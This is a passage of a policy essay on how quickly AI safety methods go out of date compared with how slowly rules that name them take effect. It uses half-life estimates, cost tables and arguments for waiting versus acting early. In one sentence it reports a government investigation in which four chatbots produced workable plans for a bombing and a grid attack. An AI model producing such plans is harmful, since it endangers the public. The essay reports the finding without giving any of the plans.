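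The 1.1-year lag is slightly too short because the Cato Institute measured only up to the final rule's publication. According to GAO, a major rule generally cannot take effect for another 60 days. With a half-life of 1.5 years, adding those 60 days lowers the share of methods not yet replaced from 60 to 56 per cent.

### The average age of a named method

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that the conditions a rule was written for may no longer exist by the time the rule takes effect. Revisions have the same weakness, because officials also base them on information that is already going out of date.

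Suppose regulators revise a rule every R years, and each version names a method that is already L years old when the version takes effect. The method is L + R years old just before the next version replaces it, so its average age is L + R/2. With a revision every two years, the average is five years if L is four, and 1.8 years if L is 0.8. Cutting a year from L lowers the average age by a year, twice as much as cutting a year from R.

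Revising a rule can also be much quicker than making the original. The EU's Digital Omnibus took eight months, compared with 51 months for the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. If the EU made an eight-month revision every two years, the average age would settle at about 1.7 years, however long the original law took. A revision that changed technical requirements would probably take longer than eight months.

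### What the measured half-lives would be

The available records give very different half-lives depending on what a rule names.

At the most detailed level, Anthropic changed what its classifiers blocked on Claude Fable four times in 153 days. Treating each change as a full replacement gives a half-life of about four weeks (0.693 × 153 ÷ 4 = 27 days). This estimate is too short for some of the classifiers, but even if the true half-life were several times longer, almost any rule that named a particular version would be out of date by the time it applied.

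Alignment techniques last longer. Seven reached leading models between March 2022 and November 2025. Their periods of use add up to about 11.5 years, counting each from its first known use to the latest evidence that developers still used it. Only one replacement is documented, so the half-life is about eight years. If Meta dropped direct preference optimization soon after Llama 3, there were two replacements and the half-life falls to about four years.

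However, the eight-year estimate is based on only one replacement, so its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.4 years to more than 300. If a rule naming these techniques took four years to make, anywhere from 14 to nearly 100 per cent of them could still be current when it took effect. Any undisclosed replacements would make the true half-life shorter.

None of the broader approaches has a recorded replacement. Learning from human preferences, training on written principles, refusal training and screening conversations have nearly 13 years of combined use at leading developers. Without a replacement, the formula cannot give a half-life, but it can give a rough minimum of 2.9 years. If the half-life were shorter, the chance of seeing no replacements would be less than 5 per cent. With a half-life of 2.9 years, 38 per cent of the approaches named in a rule that took four years to make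 would still be current when it took effect.

The assumption of a constant rate fails for benchmarks, the kind of method with the most data. In the sample that Akhtar and colleagues studied, the youngest benchmarks imply a half-life of at most 2.5 years and the oldest imply at least 4.4 years, so no single half-life fits both.

### Which assumption changes the answer most

A half-life of three years and an adoption lag of two years give a share of 63 per cent. The next table changes one assumption at a time from this baseline.

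| Assumption changed | Values compared | Share current on the first day | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of detail, full range | Half-life of four weeks (a classifier version) or eight years (a technique) | 0% or 84% | 84 |
| Level of detail, illustrative range | Half-life of 1.5 or six years | 40% or 79% | About 40 |
| Start of the clock | 5.5 years from first work or 1.5 years from the proposal, for the same 90 EPA rules | 28% or 71% | 43 |
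| Choice of instrument | 51 months (AI Act) or ten months (Code of Practice) | 37% or 82% | 45 |

A rule's level of detail matters far more than the other two assumptions if the rule might name one company's version of a method. If the rule names only techniques, the three assumptions matter about equally, and the uncertainty about how long techniques last is larger than the difference between a slow and a fast regulatory instrument.

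When the delay starts is partly a question of fact, since it runs from the last date on which drafters could still have changed a named method. For the Code of Practice, that was at most a few weeks before the developers' duties began. For EN 18286, the European standard on quality management, the working group agreed on the draft 26 months before the duties the standard supports will apply. If methods have a half-life of 1.5 years, about 97 per cent of those named in a text like the Code would still be current when the duties begin, compared with 37 per cent for a text like the standard.

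US agencies fall in between. Because a final rule has to stay close to its proposal, an agency has limited freedom to change methods after publishing the proposal. *Regulatory Velocity*, from the federal rule-tracking site frtracker.app, gives a median of 168 days from proposal to final rule for 100 recently finished rules. If methods have a half-life of 1.5 years, 81 per cent would still be current after 168 days. A contested technical rule on AI would probably take longer, as the EPA's rules on toxic air pollutants did.

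### Few duties name a method

These calculations apply only to duties that name a method. Of the 46 duties in Article 55 of the AI Act, the Code's safety chapter and California's SB 53, only one has a named method as its main demand. Even in the worst case in the first table, where 84 per cent of named methods are out of date on the first day, the expected share of outdated duties is about 2 per cent (0.84 × 1 ÷ 46). Also counting Article 55's requirement for adversarial testing raises the share to about 4 per cent.

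Other American laws take a similar approach. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, describes the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (*Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

Counting duties treats a minor reporting requirement the same as a central safety requirement, so the percentages are only a rough guide. They also describe existing law, whereas the lock-in argument is a warning about future laws. For a rule that only requires named methods, the figures in the first table apply in full.

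Regulation that avoids naming specific methods also has a drawback. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complains in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no US law or proposal at the time required a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks.

A slow response does not always leave people unprotected. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines a timing mismatch as important new capabilities reaching users faster than institutions can assess and respond to them. It points out that existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour, or that developers may delay release until better controls are ready.

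### If AI speeds up the replacement of methods

All these half-lives come from a period when people did most AI research, and AI may now be shortening them. METR, which had extensive access to Anthropic, estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research, though with considerable uncertainty. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

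If developers also replaced safety methods twice as fast, a half-life of 1.5 years would shorten to 0.75 years. The share of methods still current after 1.1 years would fall from 60 to 36 per cent, or to 22 per cent if replacement were three times as fast. But METR measured capabilities, and faster research might mostly add safety methods without replacing those already in use. Nobody has measured whether developers are dropping methods sooner.

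A steadily rising rate of replacement would be worse for slow rules than a single jump. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, considers what would happen to AI progress if the acceleration compounds. Suppose the rate at which developers replace safety methods doubled every year. The share still current would then be

2^(−(2^L − 1) / (h ln 2))

where h is the half-life at the starting rate. With a starting half-life of six years, the share for a rule that takes 1.1 years falls only from 88 to 83 per cent. For a four-year rule, it falls from 63 to 8 per cent. The assumption of annual doubling is hypothetical, but it shows that a steady half-life could badly underestimate the problem for the slowest rules.

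### The case for waiting

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute thinks a widening gap between technology and law is often a reason to wait before regulating. *The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025) borrows the idea of a real option from finance. A company that can invest later, when it knows more, gives up a valuable option by investing now. Rinehart argues that regulators have a similar option, so the case for a new rule must count the lost flexibility as well as the rule's immediate costs and benefits.

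The idea is well established in economics. *Metis AI* (2026) traces it to Arrow and Fisher, who showed in 1974 that it can be worth delaying an irreversible decision when new information is on the way. Dixit and Pindyck developed it into a general theory of investment in 1994.

In a hypothetical case, legislators are considering a rule for the next five years. There is a 50% chance that the rule will suit the technology and bring benefits worth 10 a year, and a 50% chance that it won't and will cause losses worth 8 a year. After one year, everyone will know whether it suits the technology.

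| Decision | Expected value over five years |
|---|---|
| Adopt the rule now, with no way to repeal it | 5 |
| Wait a year, then adopt it only if it suits the technology | 20 |
| Adopt it now, and repeal it after a year if it does not | 21 |

Waiting is far better than adopting a permanent rule, but slightly worse than adopting one that legislators can repeal. Rinehart's argument is therefore strongest against rules that are hard to change.

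The table assumes that a rule applies as soon as legislators decide on it. If the rule takes two years to come into force, waiting a year before starting leaves only two years of benefits, and the expected value falls to 10. Starting now, and dropping the draft if it turns out to be wrong, has an expected value of 15. A long adoption lag is therefore a reason to start early, as long as the drafters can still change or drop the draft. The example leaves out any harm from AI during the wait, which would favour acting sooner, and the cost to companies of complying with a rule that is later repealed, which would favour waiting.

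Delay preserves a real option only under certain conditions. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of when companies should adopt AI, cites three: a credible right to act later, a limit on what can go wrong in the meantime, and a real decision at the end. Regulators may not meet the first condition if Congress takes years to act, and people who fear a catastrophe would say they don't meet the second.

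Rinehart replies that AI is still regulated while lawmakers wait to pass new laws. He counts more than 500 AI-relevant federal regulations, standards and other documents, and also points to existing powers over consumer protection and product recalls. He thinks speculative risks need a federal response rather than hurried state laws, and that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention".

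But governments need information to detect problems, and they may need rules to get it. Incident reports and outside tests would help them learn whether stricter rules are necessary. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* treats a small pilot as an option between full adoption and waiting, because a company learns more from a pilot than from waiting. Reporting and testing requirements could serve the same purpose in regulation. Rinehart's argument is therefore much stronger against fixing a method in law than against requiring developers to disclose what they find.

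### The case for acting early

Economic models of climate policy involve a similar choice between acting early and waiting. In an exercise in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while early action is better if learning is slow and an irreversible tipping point may be close. AI doesn't fit either case well, because researchers are learning quickly but the systems they study are also changing quickly.

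*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a legal argument for precaution. It cites the Rio Declaration, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason for states to postpone "cost-effective measures" against irreversible damage. A duty to report incidents could easily be cost-effective, but a duty to use a filter that will be obsolete within months might not be.

Delay can also make a later rule harder to impose. One expert surveyed for *Governing rapid technological change* warned that if governments wait until a technology is widespread, the market may settle into an unsafe pattern that is harder to change.

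Karen Kornbluh, who writes the newsletter AI Accountability Project, thinks governments have already waited too long. In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (2026), she cites a government investigation in which four leading chatbots produced workable plans for a bombing and an attack on the power grid. She also argues that the usual American approach, in which Congress passes a vague law and an expert agency fills in the details, no longer works well. Judges have stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations, and the president can now fire the heads of most independent agencies.

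She proposes instead that Congress put clear duties in the statute and give experts a deadline for writing the technical standards. If the agency missed a deadline, default rules would take effect automatically, as Congress arranged for hazardous waste.

Putting duties in a statute removes one stage of rulemaking, but a statute is harder to revise than an agency rule. However, most of the duties Kornbluh lists would go out of date slowly. A requirement for a working off switch, for example, specifies what developers must be able to do but not how to engineer it.

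The default rules address a real weakness, as the EPA's record of missed deadlines shows. They would also give companies that dislike the default a reason to help the agency finish on time. But Congress would have to write the default years before anyone used it. If the default named a particular test, that test could be obsolete by the time a missed deadline brought it into force. A default that barred release until independent testers had approved a model would be less likely to go out of date.

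### Faster ways to write and revise rules

Senator Mark Kelly's plan, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would give federal agencies six months to publish hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. If those safeguards had a half-life of 1.5 years and applied on publication, 79 per cent would be current on the first day. The plan sets no date for revising them, and after four years without a revision, about 13 per cent would still be current.

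The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan bill that three members of the House of Representatives outlined in November 2026, is meant to avoid this problem. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and would give the government emergency powers over dangerous models. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs describes it as "built to adapt as the technology changes" in her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), but the announcement does not explain how the requirements would be updated.

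US agencies already have faster procedures. GAO found that they issued 128 of 1,177 major rules between January 2013 and January 2025 without publishing a proposal first. Most were interim final rules, which an agency can revise in response to comments after issuing them. Agencies asked for comments on 99 per cent of them. An AI regulator could use this procedure to replace a compromised test, but it would usually need to show good cause, such as an emergency.

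Twelve of the 128 were direct final rules, which take effect on a set date unless someone objects during the comment period. This procedure would suit a routine update to a list of tests, but a single company could stop the update by submitting an adverse comment. Eleven of the 12 rules came from the Department of Energy, which Congress has specifically authorized to set efficiency standards this way. Congress could give an AI regulator similar authority.

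The White House has moved faster still, but without creating a binding rule. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) dates the White House's executive order on advanced AI to 1 June 2026. By August, officials had finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but the White House had not released the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore could not tell which methods it names or whether they are current.

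A regulator could also track its own delays. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which is about robots and other physical systems, proposes measuring how long problems take to reach the authorities and how long the authorities take to respond. With the same measurements for frontier models, a regulator could see whether it was losing more time noticing that a test had failed or agreeing on a replacement.

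Faster procedures still need staff to use them. *Governing rapid technological change* reports a survey of experts on what would keep the AI Act up to date. Of the 18 who answered, 84 per cent rated enforcement resources as important, 78 per cent updating the law through delegated and implementing acts, and 61 per cent a technology-neutral definition of AI. The group was small and included almost nobody from industry, but the European Commission's slowness to update the 10^25 threshold supports the experts' emphasis on implementation.
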